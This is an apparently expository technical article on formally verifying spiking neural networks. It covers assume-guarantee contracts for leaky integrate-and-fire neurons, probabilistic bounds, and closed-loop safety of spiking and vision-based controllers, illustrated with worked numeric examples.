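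Approximation errors can grow as they pass from part to part. Suppose an engineer's model gives A a weight of 0.65 instead of 0.7, an error of 7 per cent. The modelled A then fires at every third step instead of every second. If A feeds a neuron C with weight 0.76 and the usual threshold and leak, the real C fires at every fourth spike from A, while the modelled C never fires. The error bound for CogSpike's rounded weights covers one neuron for one step, so it does not limit errors that build up this way.

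Multiplying the firing rates of A and B is an easy approximation, but it predicts one spike in six when there are actually none.

### Probabilities that shrink

If each component works only with a certain probability, the guarantee for the whole network weakens as the network grows. Suppose a network works whenever all its components do, and each component works with probability 0.999. The probability that at least one of 100 components fails is at most the sum of their individual failure probabilities, 100 × 0.001 = 0.1, so all 100 work with probability at least 0.90. This limit, called the union bound, holds whether or not the failures are independent. For 1,000 components the sum is 1, so the bound gives no useful information.

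| Components | Guaranteed minimum | If failures are independent | If all components fail together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.990 | 0.990 | 0.999 |
| 100 | 0.900 | 0.905 | 0.999 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.368 | 0.999 |

The guaranteed minimum is the true value if no two components ever fail at the same time, so nobody can improve it without knowing how the failures are related. Independence is hard to justify for neurons on one chip, because they share a temperature and a power supply. If failures coincide, everything works more often than the minimum implies, but a design that relies on a backup becomes less reliable.

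Running a network for longer has the same effect as making it larger. Lynch and Musco analyse a circuit that selects one of n input channels and then uses n gates to pass on only that channel. If the selection fails with probability δ and each gate errs at each step with probability at most δ′, the circuit works for t steps with probability at least (1 − δ)(1 − δ′)^(n·t). With 10 channels, 1,000 steps and δ′ = 0.001, the factor for the gates is about 0.00005. To keep that factor at 0.9, each gate could err only about once in 100,000 steps.

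Lynch and Musco can multiply these probabilities because the bound for the gates holds for every input and every earlier history. A probability computed for one input can't be multiplied this way. B fires with probability 1 under constant input and with probability 0 when A drives it, so treating B as perfectly reliable in such a product would give a false result.

### Why not verify the whole network at once?

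For small deterministic circuits, there is little reason to argue from the parts, because the complete network can be verified directly. A model checker that examined A and B together would show that B never fires. De Maria and colleagues verified their couplings this way, in circuits of up to 20 neurons. Kind2 took at most 0.36 seconds for coupled archetypes and 54 seconds for circuits that included a pattern generator.

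The proofs about trained controllers and classifiers also treated each network as a whole. They were feasible because each proof covered a narrow set of inputs, such as one image with a single shifted spike.

Random firing makes whole-network verification much harder. In the deterministic setting of Zandian Jazi and colleagues, a chain of four neurons has 42 reachable states, compared with 362,289 in the full random model. Without refractory periods, adding a second random neuron multiplies the number of states by about 4, adding a third by about 12, and adding a fourth by about 25. Zandian Jazi and colleagues attribute this increase to later neurons receiving more varied inputs. Even if the factor stayed at 25, a chain of ten neurons would have more than a trillion states.

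Even where it is feasible, a whole-network check does not deal with every cause of failure.

| Cause of failure | What a check of the whole network achieves |
|---|---|
| Unmet input conditions | Exposes them between the parts, but not at the network's outer inputs |
| Feedback | Exposes it |
| Added delay | Exposes it if the model includes the hardware's delays |
| Shared hardware | Exposes conflicts only if the model includes the routers and cores |
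| Approximation | Leaves the error in place if the check uses the same approximate model |
| Shrinking probabilities | Gives the model's actual probability instead of a loose bound, but cannot raise it |

If a designer replaces one neuron, the proof about the whole network must be redone, while proofs about the untouched parts remain valid. This is one reason to look for a sound way of combining proofs, but that work is at an early stage for spiking networks. Bahrami and colleagues built their Coq library with larger networks in mind but leave the composition of archetypes to future work. Zandian Jazi and colleagues also name compositional verification as a future direction.

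A whole-network proof also needs conditions on its input. Suppose the repaired circuit, with the extra path between A and B, passes a complete check under constant input. If the sensor driving A then spikes only every other step, A's potential never exceeds 0.7/(1 − 0.25) ≈ 0.93, so the entire circuit stays silent.

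## What would assume-guarantee contracts for spiking components have to say?

Neurons A and B failed as a pair because nobody had compared the spikes A supplies with the spikes B needs. An assume-guarantee contract records both, so an engineer can compare them before connecting the parts.

In *Specifying and Analyzing Networked and Layered Control Systems Operating on Multiple Clocks*, Incer, Csomay-Shanklin and colleagues (2024) compare contracts to component datasheets. They trace the idea to the preconditions and postconditions that programmers attach to software. They credit Abadi and Lamport with a principle for combining such specifications, and Benveniste and colleagues with extending contracts to systems of any kind.

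### Contracts and the basic rule

A contract is a pair (a, g), where a is the assumption about a component's surroundings and g is the guarantee. A component implements the contract if all its possible behaviors satisfy a → g.

The basic rule for combining two components is that if M₁ guarantees P whenever Q holds, and M₂ guarantees Q, then M₁ and M₂ together guarantee P. Anything the pair does is something both M₁ and M₂ can do, so Q holds by M₂'s guarantee, and P then follows from M₁'s. M₂ usually has an assumption too, which the next component upstream must guarantee, and so on back to the sensors.

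The original neuron B (weight 0.6, threshold 1, leak factor 0.5) fires every third step if it receives a spike every step. Neuron A (weight 0.7) supplies a spike only every second step. A's guarantee doesn't imply B's assumption, so the check fails before anyone assembles the circuit. A failed check shows only that these two contracts don't prove the desired property. In this case the circuit is in fact silent, but the check could also have failed because B's contract required more input than B needs.

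Raising B's weight to 0.9 repairs the pair. The new B implements the contract "if a spike arrives every second step, B emits a spike every fourth step", and A's output satisfies the assumption. The trace again omits spike travel time from A to B.

| Step | A's potential | A's output | B's potential | B's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.05 | 1 | 0.90 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.45 | 0 |
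| 4 | 1.05 | 1 | 1.125 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.70 | 0 | 0 (reset) | 0 |
| 6 | 1.05 | 1 | 0.90 | 0 |
| 7 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.45 | 0 |
| 8 | 1.05 | 1 | 1.125 | 1 |

This contract is brittle because a single late spike makes its assumption false and leaves B with no guarantee. A contract that limits the largest gap between spikes is less brittle. The next table gives the longest possible gap between output spikes, in steps, for each limit on the gap between input spikes.

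| Neuron | Input gap at most 1 | At most 2 | At most 3 | At most 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, weight 0.7 | 2 | No guarantee | No guarantee | No guarantee |
| Original B, weight 0.6 | 3 | No guarantee | No guarantee | No guarantee |
| New B, weight 0.9 | 2 | 4 | 6 | No guarantee |
| Delayer, weight 1 or more | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

An engineer can now chain neurons by looking up the numbers in their contracts. With constant input, A's output gap is 2, and the new B turns a gap of 2 into a gap of 4. A third neuron would have to accept gaps of 4, so it would need a weight above 0.9375. If it fired at every second spike it received, a fourth neuron would receive spikes with gaps of 8 and need a weight above 0.996. Unless the fourth neuron is a delayer, its weight must be within 0.4 per cent of the threshold, which is hard to achieve on an analog chip. The engineer can find this problem from the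 contracts before simulating the chain.

### Replacing and combining contracts

One contract refines another if it assumes no more and, wherever the other's assumption holds, guarantees at least as much. For example, a contract that assumes input gaps of up to 3 and guarantees output gaps of up to 6 refines one that assumes input gaps of up to 2 and guarantees the same output gaps. A neuron that implements the first contract can therefore replace one that implements the second without a new proof for the rest of the circuit.

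Refinement also helps with manufacturing differences. A neuron with any weight of at least 0.8 satisfies the contract "input gaps up to 2, output gaps up to 4", because the second spike then brings the potential to at least 0.8 + 0.2 = 1. The new B's weight could therefore be 11 per cent too small without affecting the circuit's proof.

Incer and colleagues define the composition of two contracts (a, g) and (a′, g′) as a new contract with these parts:

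- **Assumption:** (a ∧ a′) ∨ (a ∧ ¬g) ∨ (a′ ∧ ¬g′)
- **Guarantee:** (a → g) ∧ (a′ → g′)

The assumption means that the surroundings must behave so that, if both components keep to their contracts, both components' assumptions hold. For A and the new B, a spike at every step is enough, since A then supplies what B needs. Composition is useful because, as Incer and colleagues state, if the composed contract refines the contract wanted for the whole system, then any two components that implement their own contracts will together implement the system's contract.

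Contracts can always be composed, so the existence of a composed contract does not show that the components work together. A and the original B also have a composed contract, but its assumption requires A to fire at every step. A never fires at two consecutive steps, so the assumption never holds and the contract is vacuous. A tool that composes contracts should therefore check that the resulting assumption can hold.

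Some contracts are impossible to implement, such as one that requires a neuron to spike one step before each unpredictable input spike. Oca, Hermo and Bolotov explain in *A Correct Algorithm for Identifying Independent Variable Sets in Reactive Systems* that a contract (A, G) is realisable, meaning some component can implement it, exactly when the formula A → G is realisable. For properties in linear temporal logic, deciding this can take time doubly exponential in the length of the formula. A designer who already has a neuron can instead check whether that neuron satisfies the contract, which is much easier.

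### When components feed each other

When two components form a loop, each one's guarantee serves as the other's assumption, and this circular reasoning can prove things that are false. Suppose neurons D and E excite each other, with weights at least as large as the threshold, and receive no other input. Each satisfies the contract "if the other neuron eventually fires, this one does too". Using each guarantee to satisfy the other's assumption, we would conclude that both neurons fire. But if both start from rest, neither ever fires, as the Coq theorem about the positive loop shows.

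The ring of four noisy neurons that Lynch and Musco analyse behaves similarly. If its two external neurons and its hidden neurons are all silent at the start, the ring very probably stays silent for a long time. Each neuron has a small chance δ of firing without input, so the ring eventually starts firing. With δ at one in a million, the first stray spike takes about 250,000 steps on average. The conclusion that both external neurons eventually fire is then true, but because of noise rather than the contracts.

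Adding a deadline doesn't fix the argument, because two neurons that never fire still satisfy the contract "if the other neuron has fired by step t − 1, this one has fired by step t". One component has to guarantee a first spike without assuming that the other has already fired.

For safety properties, circular reasoning works if each guarantee at step t depends only on assumptions up to step t − 1. *Compositional Set Invariance in Network Systems with Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (Chen, Anderson and colleagues, 2018) proves such a result for networks of controlled physical subsystems. Each subsystem assumes that its neighbours' outputs have stayed within their limits up to some time T, and guarantees that its own state stays in its safe set until one step after T. If every subsystem starts in its safe set, the guarantees at each step satisfy the assumptions needed for the next, so every subsystem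 stays in its safe set indefinitely.

To apply this to spiking neurons, suppose D and E each have a threshold of 1 and a leak factor of 0.5. Each receives a constant external input of weight 0.3 and excites the other with weight 0.6. If E could fire at any time, D's potential could reach 0.9 and then 1.35, so we could not prove that D stays silent. But we can prove the contract "if the other neuron has been silent up to step t − 1, this neuron is silent up to step t", because the external input alone never brings the potential above 0.3/(1 − 0.5) = 0.6. Both neurons start from rest and are silent at step 1, so by induction they are silent at every later step.

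The pair's behaviour depends on its starting state as well as on the contracts. If a fault makes E emit one spike after both potentials have settled near 0.6, D's potential reaches 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.6 = 1.2 and D fires. One step later E's potential is 0.15 + 0.3 + 0.6 = 1.05, so E fires too, and the two then alternate for ever.

The delay between the neurons matters too. If spikes arrived within the same step, each neuron's contract would require it to be silent at step t if its partner is silent at step t. Two neurons that both fire at step t also satisfy these contracts, so the contracts would not prove that either neuron is silent. A synaptic delay of at least one step removes the problem. On a chip without a common time step, the designer would need to prove a minimum delivery time.

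### Tightening a contract

Chen and colleagues also show how to improve a valid contract by using its guarantee as the next assumption. Suppose D and E excite each other with weight 0.5 instead of 0.6. The designer wants a lower limit on the gap between one neuron's spikes and starts by assuming nothing about its partner.

| Round | Partner's spikes are at least this far apart | Highest potential 1, 2 and 3 steps after a spike | Proved gap between own spikes |
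|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 step (no restriction) | 0.80, 1.20 (may fire) | At least 2 steps |
| 2 | 2 steps | 0.80, 0.95, 1.15 (may fire) | At least 3 steps |
| 3 | 3 steps | 0.80, 0.95, 1.025 (may fire) | At least 3 steps |

The third round brings no improvement, so the procedure stops. Each neuron can fire at most once every three steps, which is useful if their spikes share a router or drive a motor. Every round starts from a proved fact, so the reasoning is not circular.

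### What a spiking interface has to specify

Contracts for conventional controllers usually limit the size of a signal. All spikes are the same size, so a spiking contract has to describe their timing.

| Item | Example of a requirement | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Largest gap | Input spikes at most 3 steps apart | The potential leaks away between spikes |
| Smallest gap | Input spikes at least 3 steps apart | Spikes arrive in the refractory period and have no effect |
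| Latency | Output within 4 steps of the first input | Two spikes that should coincide arrive at different times |
| Jitter | Each spike at most 1 step late | A gap grows beyond what the next neuron tolerates |
| Starting state | All potentials at 0 and no spikes in transit | A leftover spike keeps a loop active |
| Traffic | At most 500 spikes per step | Two networks overload a router that handles 1,000 |
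| Probability | Correct for 1,000 steps with probability 0.99 | Small error rates add up unnoticed |

A firing rate can't replace the limits on gaps. Suppose a source emits one spike every four steps on average. The new B never fires if the spikes are evenly spaced, but if the source emits two consecutive spikes every eight steps, B fires at the second spike of every pair.

Jitter can lengthen the gaps between spikes. If a source should spike every second step but any spike may arrive one step late, gaps can reach 3 steps, which the new B tolerates. If a spike can be two steps late, gaps can reach 4 steps, and B's contract no longer applies.

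"Every second step" also depends on which component's steps are counted. Incer and colleagues developed a logic for components that run on different clocks, in which each contract uses its component's own clock. They argue that contracts should also state how fresh a component's input data must be. Suppose A runs in steps of 1 millisecond and the new B in steps of 0.5 milliseconds, with a leak factor of 0.5 per step. A's spikes arrive every 2 milliseconds, which is every fourth step for B, so B stays silent. The mismatch is obvious when both contracts are written in milliseconds, because A guarantees gaps of at most 2 milliseconds and B requires gaps of at most 1.5.

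When a component has several outputs, its contract can sometimes be split into one for each output. Oca and colleagues study when a specification splits in this way. "Whenever the input spikes, outputs 1 and 2 both fire at the next step" splits into one requirement per output. "At some step, outputs 1 and 2 fire together" does not, because separate requirements would let the outputs fire at different times. A neuron that detects coincident spikes depends on this joint timing, so separate contracts for its two inputs would not be enough.

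### Finding the assumptions

Ghasemi, Sadraddini and Belta (2020) write in *Compositional Synthesis via a Convex Parameterization of Assume-Guarantee Contracts* that designing contracts, especially circular ones, is much harder than using supplied ones. Several methods can do part of the design work.

The simplest way to find a contract is to fix its form and search for the numbers. Ghasemi and colleagues note that for monotone systems, in which dynamics and specifications preserve an ordering, the search for assumptions can become a binary search. A spiking neuron isn't monotone in general, because an extra input spike can cause an early output spike and a reset that delays later ones. But a limit on the largest gap between input spikes still allows binary search, since raising the limit only adds permitted spike trains. If the designer wants the new B's output gaps to stay within 6 steps,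 a model checker can search input gaps from 1 to 100 and find in about seven checks that the largest acceptable one is 3.

Chen and colleagues propose a method for whole networks that samples how each subsystem's guarantee depends on its assumption, then uses a central optimisation to choose compatible values for them. The table of output gaps above is a small example of this sampling. They report that the effort grows linearly with network size when connections are sparse. For spiking networks, the difficulty would be the number of inputs per neuron. With ten possible gap limits per input, a neuron with 3 inputs has 1,000 combinations to sample, and one with 100 inputs has 10^100.

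Ghasemi and colleagues avoid exhaustive sampling for linear systems by describing contracts so that the correct combinations form a convex set. They guide the search with a measure of how far a candidate is from being correct. That method doesn't transfer directly to spiking neurons, because thresholds and resets aren't linear. For example, the new B's output gap goes from 6 to infinity when its input gap goes from 3 to 4, and a gradual search can't detect such a jump in advance.

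Chen and colleagues mention that for systems with discrete states, algorithms can generate contracts automatically. One common approach learns the assumption from counterexamples. It would work as follows for A and the new B, if B's output gaps must not exceed 4:

1. The learner proposes no assumption at all. The model checker finds that B stays silent if no spikes arrive.
2. The learner proposes input gaps of at most 3. The model checker finds a spike train that produces an output gap of 6.
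3. The learner proposes input gaps of at most 2, and B passes.
4. The model checker confirms that A supplies such gaps under constant input, and the proof is complete.

If A had failed the last check, the tool would feed the spike train that caused the failure to B. If B's output then violated the requirement, the designer would have found a real fault. If B's output still met the requirement, the assumption would be stricter than necessary, and the learner would relax it.

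### Contracts with probabilities

For randomly firing neurons, both the assumption and the guarantee may hold only with some probability. Suppose an upstream network delivers a permitted spike train with probability at least p, and the next network works with probability at least q on every permitted train. If the two networks' random choices are independent and no spikes flow back, the pair works with probability at least p·q. If the networks share a source of noise, such as the power supply, the probability may be lower than p·q.

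The figure q has to hold for every input train the assumption permits, not just on average. A model checker can compute the worst case by treating the input as a free choice among those trains. The model is then a Markov decision process, which combines free choices with random events. PRISM supports these as well as the Markov chains that researchers have used for spiking networks so far.

Lynch and Musco's definition of the winner-takes-all problem has the form of a timed, probabilistic contract. The assumption is that at least one input fires and that the set of firing inputs never changes. The guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the circuit settles within t_c steps on a single output that corresponds to a firing input, and keeps it for t_s steps. If the assumption fails, the definition permits any behaviour. Lynch and Musco give a circuit that meets this specification,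 with a settling time that grows only logarithmically with the number of inputs if the weights are large enough. They also prove that if two compatible networks each solve their own problem, the combined network solves the combined problem.

Few spiking components could discharge that assumption. In an unchanging pattern, each input fires at every step or never, but a filter such as A or B alternates between spikes and silence, and a noisy neuron can't guarantee a constant output forever.

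A time limit makes the assumption more realistic. In Lynch and Musco's model, behavior up to a given step does not depend on later inputs, so the pattern only has to stay constant for t_c + t_s steps. Suppose that period is 1,000 steps, and each of ten input neurons deviates from its pattern with probability at most one in a million per step. The pattern then stays constant with probability at least 0.99. If the winner-takes-all circuit also works with probability 0.99, then by the union bound the whole arrangement works with probability at least 0.98.

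Feedback requires a bound at each step, given everything that has happened before. Lynch and Musco use such bounds along a chain of firings to show that if x₁ alone fires at the start of their ring, both x₁ and x₂ fire at step 4 with probability at least (1 − δ)⁷.

| Step | Neurons that must fire | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The hidden neuron between x₁ and x₂ | 1 − δ |
| 2 | x₂ | 1 − δ |
| 3 | x₂ and the hidden neuron leading back to x₁ | (1 − δ)² |
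| 4 | x₁, x₂ and the same hidden neuron | (1 − δ)³ |

With δ at 0.01, the bound is about 0.93. Over longer periods, the bound depends heavily on what the contract requires. If all four neurons must fire at every step, each further step multiplies the bound by about 0.97, and after 100 steps it is below 0.05. The ring is much more reliable than that, because one missed spike rarely stops it. A contract that allowed an occasional miss would give a more useful bound but take more work to prove.

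### How far the work on spiking networks has got

In a 2025 article, Yao and colleagues describe the kind of contract they want. If small circuits respond quickly and reliably enough, a larger network built from them should meet a similar requirement. The article doesn't yet contain such a contract. Its seven properties concern individual circuits, and Yao and colleagues largely leave requirements on the whole network to future work. They add that neither PRISM nor the simulator Nengo directly supports assume-guarantee contracts.

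B's assumption is about which spikes A sends, so setting A's weight to 0.7 is not enough to establish it. Someone still has to prove that a neuron with that weight sends those spikes. Yao and colleagues are therefore too optimistic when they consider the assumption side fairly simple because the user only has to set the neurons' parameters to the desired values.

For networks too large for model checking, they suggest adding observers to Nengo simulations but leave open how many runs would be needed. If the simulated inputs are representative, the 3/n limit for random tests gives the number. The result is only a statistical estimate, so anyone who uses it to discharge an assumption should include its uncertainty in the final claim.

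In June 2026, Zandian Jazi and colleagues wrote that the approach of Yao and colleagues enables rigorous contracts, which overstates what the 2025 Yao article provides. The future work they list for their own tool includes compositional verification based on archetypes and an extension to recurrent networks, which would require circular contracts. Nobody appears to have published a worked set of assume-guarantee contracts for a network of LIF neurons. Lynch and Musco's theory comes closest, but its neurons store no potential, so it can't express the leak that makes B fail.

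### Is writing the contracts as hard as the original problem?

For small deterministic circuits, which Kind2 can check whole, writing contracts is probably harder than verifying the circuit. Contracts could still be worth the effort if the designer expects to replace parts often.

The case for contracts is better for networks that fire at random. The formula of Zandian Jazi and colleagues gives at most 10,890 combinations of values for one chain neuron with refractory periods. Adding a counter that enforces input gaps of at most 3 steps roughly triples that number, to about 33,000. Ten neurons would then need ten separate checks of at most that size, whereas the combined model could have around 10^40 combinations. Far fewer states are reachable in both cases, but the number of separate checks grows in proportion to the number of neurons, while the size of the combined model grows exponentially.

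Some evidence also comes from software. Dardik and Kang (2025), in *Compositional Inductive Invariant Inference via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, split a system into components, give each a contract and look for a local invariant that proves it. For neurons D and E, each local invariant would be that the neuron's potential is below 0.6 and it has not fired, which holds as long as the other neuron does not fire. Together, the local invariants form an invariant of the whole system, which avoids having to find a complicated one for all the parts at once. Dardik and Kang applied the method to a standard database protocol and to an industrial one used at MongoDB, which they say was beyond all existing automatic methods of this kind. The second proof still needed some human help. Two database protocols are also weak evidence about spiking networks, whose behaviour depends on leaking potentials and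 exact timing.

The objection is strongest for trained networks. Training sets the weights, so nobody knows what a hidden neuron is supposed to guarantee. Bound propagation can be seen as generating contracts for such neurons automatically, since it computes limits on each layer's output from limits on its input. Those contracts take little computation to produce but are often weak, like the S-IBP bounds on the original B's spike count. A sharper contract would have to specify which combinations of spike trains are possible, and a layer of 100 neurons over 10 steps has up to 2^1,000 of these combinations.

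A designer can avoid much of this difficulty by placing component boundaries where engineers have already decided what the spikes mean, for example between a trained network and the circuit that acts on its output. Contracts are easiest to write there, and the trained network can remain a single component with its own whole-network proof, however narrow that proof is.

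## Does a verified network make the machine it controls safe?

A controller can meet its contract while the machine it controls crashes. A proof about a network extends only as far as its output, and the effect of that output depends on the physical system being controlled, which engineers call the plant.

Suppose a plant's distance x from a target position follows the rule x(k+1) = 1.2·x(k) + u(k), where u is the controller's output. Without control, the distance grows by 20 per cent at every step. The plant is safe as long as |x| is at most 5. A designer has proved that a spiking controller's output always lies between −1 and 1. A controller that never fires satisfies this specification because its output is always 0. With that controller, a plant that starts at x = 1 reaches about 5.16 after nine steps, which is outside the safe range.

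| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1.00 | 1.20 | 1.44 | 1.73 | 2.07 | 2.49 | 2.99 | 3.58 | 4.30 | 5.16 |

The plant leaves the safe region at step 9, although the output never left its certified range.

A range that guarantees safety has to depend on x. The next state is safe exactly when u lies between −5 − 1.2x and 5 − 1.2x. If the plant starts in the safe region and the controller keeps u within these limits at every step, the plant stays there, by induction. At x = 1 the limits are −6.2 and 3.8, so any output between −1 and 1 keeps the next state safe. At x = 4.3 the upper limit is −0.16, so a silent network, whose output is 0, lets the plant leave the safe region.

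A better controller outputs −1 when x is 3 or more, 1 when x is −3 or less, and 0 in between. If x starts at 1, this controller keeps it below 3.6. Both this controller and the silent one have outputs within the certified range, so the certificate cannot be used to distinguish them. The output-range proofs in *Configuring Safe Spiking Neural Controllers for Cyber-Physical Systems through Formal Verification* have the same limitation.

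### Following the loop

*Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) separates open-loop verification, which checks a network's outputs for a given set of inputs, from closed-loop verification, which includes the plant (the system the network controls). The usual closed-loop method is reachability analysis, which computes the states the system can enter within some period from a given set of starting states. If none of these states is unsafe, the model is safe for that period.

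An analysis that uses only the output certificate can't rule out a failure at step 3, because it ignores how the output depends on the state. If u can be anything between −1 and 1, a plant that starts at x = 1 can be anywhere from 0.2 to 2.2 after one step, from −0.76 to 3.64 after two, and from −1.91 to 5.37 after three.

Keeping that link takes care even with a simple controller. Suppose u = −0.5x, so the true rule is x(k+1) = 0.7·x(k) and the plant settles at 0. If x is between 0.9 and 1.1, a verifier that computes separate intervals for 1.2x and −0.5x and then adds them gets 0.53 to 0.87 for the next state, whereas the true range is 0.63 to 0.77. The computed interval becomes 1.7 times wider at every step, and by step 8 it extends beyond 5. Good tools avoid this by tracking how the quantities depend on each other.

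Verifying systems controlled by conventional neural networks is an established field. Researchers compare their tools every year or so in ARCH-COMP, a friendly competition with a category for such systems. The review *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) still lists scalability and the narrow range of properties that users can express among current challenges. According to *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023), closed-loop proofs exist for systems with a few sensor readings but become intractable when the input is an image.

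### What a spiking controller adds to the problem

A spiking controller carries its membrane potentials from one step to the next, so the same plant position can be safe or unsafe depending on what the neurons have stored. Suppose a sensor sends neuron B (weight 0.6, threshold 1, leak factor 0.5) a spike whenever x is at least 1, and each spike from B applies u = −1. At x = 1.45, everything depends on B's potential:

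- **B starts from rest.** It fires at every third step. Between spikes the plant gains slightly more than each spike takes away, so x is 1.51 after three steps, 1.60 after six, and more than 5 at step 22.
- **B has a leftover potential of 0.9 from the previous step.** It fires at once and brings x down to 0.74. From then on, x stays below 1.73.

A closed-loop proof therefore has to follow the plant and every neuron together, including both possibilities whenever it is unclear whether a neuron fires.

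Latency is another difficulty, because a network that runs for several time steps before it produces a command acts on an old measurement. The three-level controller described above tolerates a delay of one plant step. From x = 1, the plant peaks at 4.30 and comes back. With a delay of two steps, the first push would arrive at step 9, when x is already 5.16, so the verified controller performs no better than the silent one.

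Designers can limit this delay by capping the encoding window, the number of time steps the network gets per command. *Configuring Safe Spiking Neural Controllers for Cyber-Physical Systems through Formal Verification* sets the cap at the control period divided by the time the hardware needs for one network step. With a period of 20 milliseconds and 1.5 milliseconds per step, the cap is 13 steps. This ensures that each command is ready before the next one is due, but the plant keeps moving while the network computes, so the closed-loop model still has to include the delay.

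Pradhan and colleagues attempted both model checking and statistical verification on their spiking PID and car-following controllers. Statistical verification uses many simulated runs to estimate how likely a property is to hold, so it gives weaker evidence than an exhaustive check.

### Closed-loop theorems for small spiking controllers

Control theorists have obtained stronger results by designing the network by hand. In *Analysis of a Simple Neuromorphic Controller for Linear Systems*, Petri, Scheres and colleagues (2024) study an unstable plant with a single state x that grows at rate a without control. One LIF neuron accumulates x while it is positive, and a second accumulates −x while it is negative. When either neuron reaches its threshold Δ, it resets and gives the plant a sudden push of fixed size α in the opposite direction. The proof includes the neurons' potentials in the system's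 state.

The designer picks a number ρ between 0 and 1. If μ is the neurons' leak rate, the theorem requires Δ to be at most ρα/(μ + a). The starting value of |x| must be at most σΨ, where Ψ = α(1+ρ)/((1+ρ)² − 1) and σ is below 1 but not too small, and both potentials must start at 0. After j spikes, the theorem then guarantees

|x| ≤ γ^j·|x(0)| + 2α, where γ² = 1 − (1−σ)(1+ρ)².

Suppose x grows at a rate of 0.2 per second, the neurons leak at 0.3 per second, and each spike moves x by 0.5. With ρ = 0.1 and σ = 0.9, the threshold can be at most 0.1 and x can start anywhere up to 2.36 from the target. The theorem then guarantees that |x| never exceeds 3.36 and eventually stays close to or below 1. It can't guarantee that x settles at 0, because every spike moves x by the same amount. For a threshold of 0.1, it also guarantees that spikes are at least about 28 milliseconds apart.

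This theorem applies to the loop itself and covers a continuous range of starting positions for unlimited time. But it holds only under narrow conditions. The plant must have one state and be exactly linear, and the pushes must be instantaneous and equal in size. There must also be no delay, so the theorem would not cover a chip that took 50 milliseconds to deliver a spike.

The 2024 proof is practically impossible to extend to plants with several states because it uses an explicit formula for the plant's motion between spikes. *Emulation-based Neuromorphic Control for the Stabilization of LTI Systems* (Petri, Scheres and colleagues, 2025), from the same group, uses a different method that works for linear plants with any number of states and with several inputs and outputs. The method starts with a conventional controller that stabilises the plant, such as u = K·y for a measurement y, and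 makes spiking neurons imitate it.

The imitation works because a non-leaky neuron keeps a running total of its input. If it fires each time the accumulated measurement grows by Δ, and each spike has size α = K·Δ, then the sum of its spikes always stays within one spike of the total that the conventional controller would have applied. Smaller, more frequent spikes make the imitation closer. The second half of the proof shows that a stable linear plant turns a small accumulated error into a small error in its state. Together, the two halves bound the distance between the spiking system and the conventional one at all times.

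This method doesn't search through spike patterns, so it avoids the state-space explosion of model checking. However, it relies on every neuron having a known function, which isn't the case in a trained network with hundreds of hidden neurons. Petri and colleagues write that systematic methods for designing and analysing spiking controllers are lacking.

### When the controller sees through a camera

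So far the controller has received x, or something close to it. Many machines have to work x out from images, which makes it hard to specify what the correct output is. Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu (2018), in *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components*, note that a colour picture of 1,000 by 600 pixels has 256^1,800,000 possible values. Nobody can write down the correct answer for each. For some pictures the pixels don't determine the answer, since a photograph of a red traffic light on a billboard can look just like a real traffic light.

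One proposal is to use contracts to show that a system has a safety property, such as that a car stops within three seconds when a traffic light turns red. Under the first contract, which covers the brakes and the vehicle, the car stops within three seconds if the classifier reports "red". The second contract covers the classifier, which is a neural network, and consists of many statements of the form "every image within distance r of this known image gets the same label". Together, the two contracts are supposed to imply the safety property.

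The guarantee holds only for images inside the proved regions. A photograph of a red light in heavy rain may fall outside all of them, and the second contract then provides no guarantee. Păsăreanu and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is conditional and propose run-time guards that detect such inputs and trigger a fail-safe action.

The property also simplifies the real requirement, which is not to enter the intersection. A car travelling at 54 kilometres an hour that brakes evenly to a halt in three seconds covers 22.5 metres. If the car is 10 metres from the light when it turns red, the car satisfies the formula but stops in the middle of the intersection. Păsăreanu and her co-authors mention that a full version would need a condition on the distance to the light.

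They had tested the region method on ACAS Xu, an experimental collision-avoidance system for drones, which uses 45 networks that each take five input values. Starting from 2.66 million inputs with known answers, they proved 177 regions safe. In 125 of these, the network always gives the right advice, and in the other 52 it never gives one kind of wrong advice. One region contains every input whose five values differ from those of a central point by a total of at most 0.28. If each scaled value spans a range of length 1, that region covers less than 0.05 per cent of the input space.

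The 2018 paper left open how such contracts relate to the safety of the whole system. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) answers this by working backwards. Its case study is an experimental system that steers an aircraft along the centre line of a taxiway. TaxiNet, a conventional 24-layer network, uses camera images to estimate the aircraft's distance from the line and its heading. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the line and turn no more than 35 degrees away from it. TaxiNet's outputs always lie in the safe range, but the aircraft can still leave the taxiway, much as the plant escapes under the silent controller.

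The method has three steps:

1. Replace the network with perfect perception and check that the controller and aircraft are safe. If they aren't, the fault lies elsewhere.
2. Remove the network altogether, let the estimates be anything, and trace every failure back to the last estimate that could have prevented it.
3. Collect the sequences of estimates that never lead to failure. They form the weakest assumption, meaning that any network that satisfies it keeps the aircraft safe, and any network that doesn't can cause a failure.

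The result shows which mistakes matter. For instance, if the aircraft is well to the right of the line and pointing further right, three of the nine possible rough estimates are acceptable, though only one is correct. This gives developers a specification they could not have written by looking at images. It is also compact. In the coarsest model, the controller and aircraft have 99 states, and the assumption for use during operation has 7. In the finest model, the counts are 92,709 and 301, and the computation took 82 seconds.

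Someone still has to prove that the camera and network satisfy the assumption. Păsăreanu and colleagues consider that infeasible because nobody can model the camera and its surroundings precisely enough, so they use the assumption as a run-time monitor instead.

### Error limits and error rates

A perception contract is a less detailed alternative. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) describes such contracts as assuming a limit on how far the vision system's estimate can be off, tight enough to prove the closed loop safe. In the example plant, x must not exceed 5/1.2 = 4.17 at any step without a push. The three-level controller pushes once the estimate reaches 3, so the plant stays safe with an error of up to 1.16. If commands also arrive one step late, the largest acceptable error falls to 0.47.

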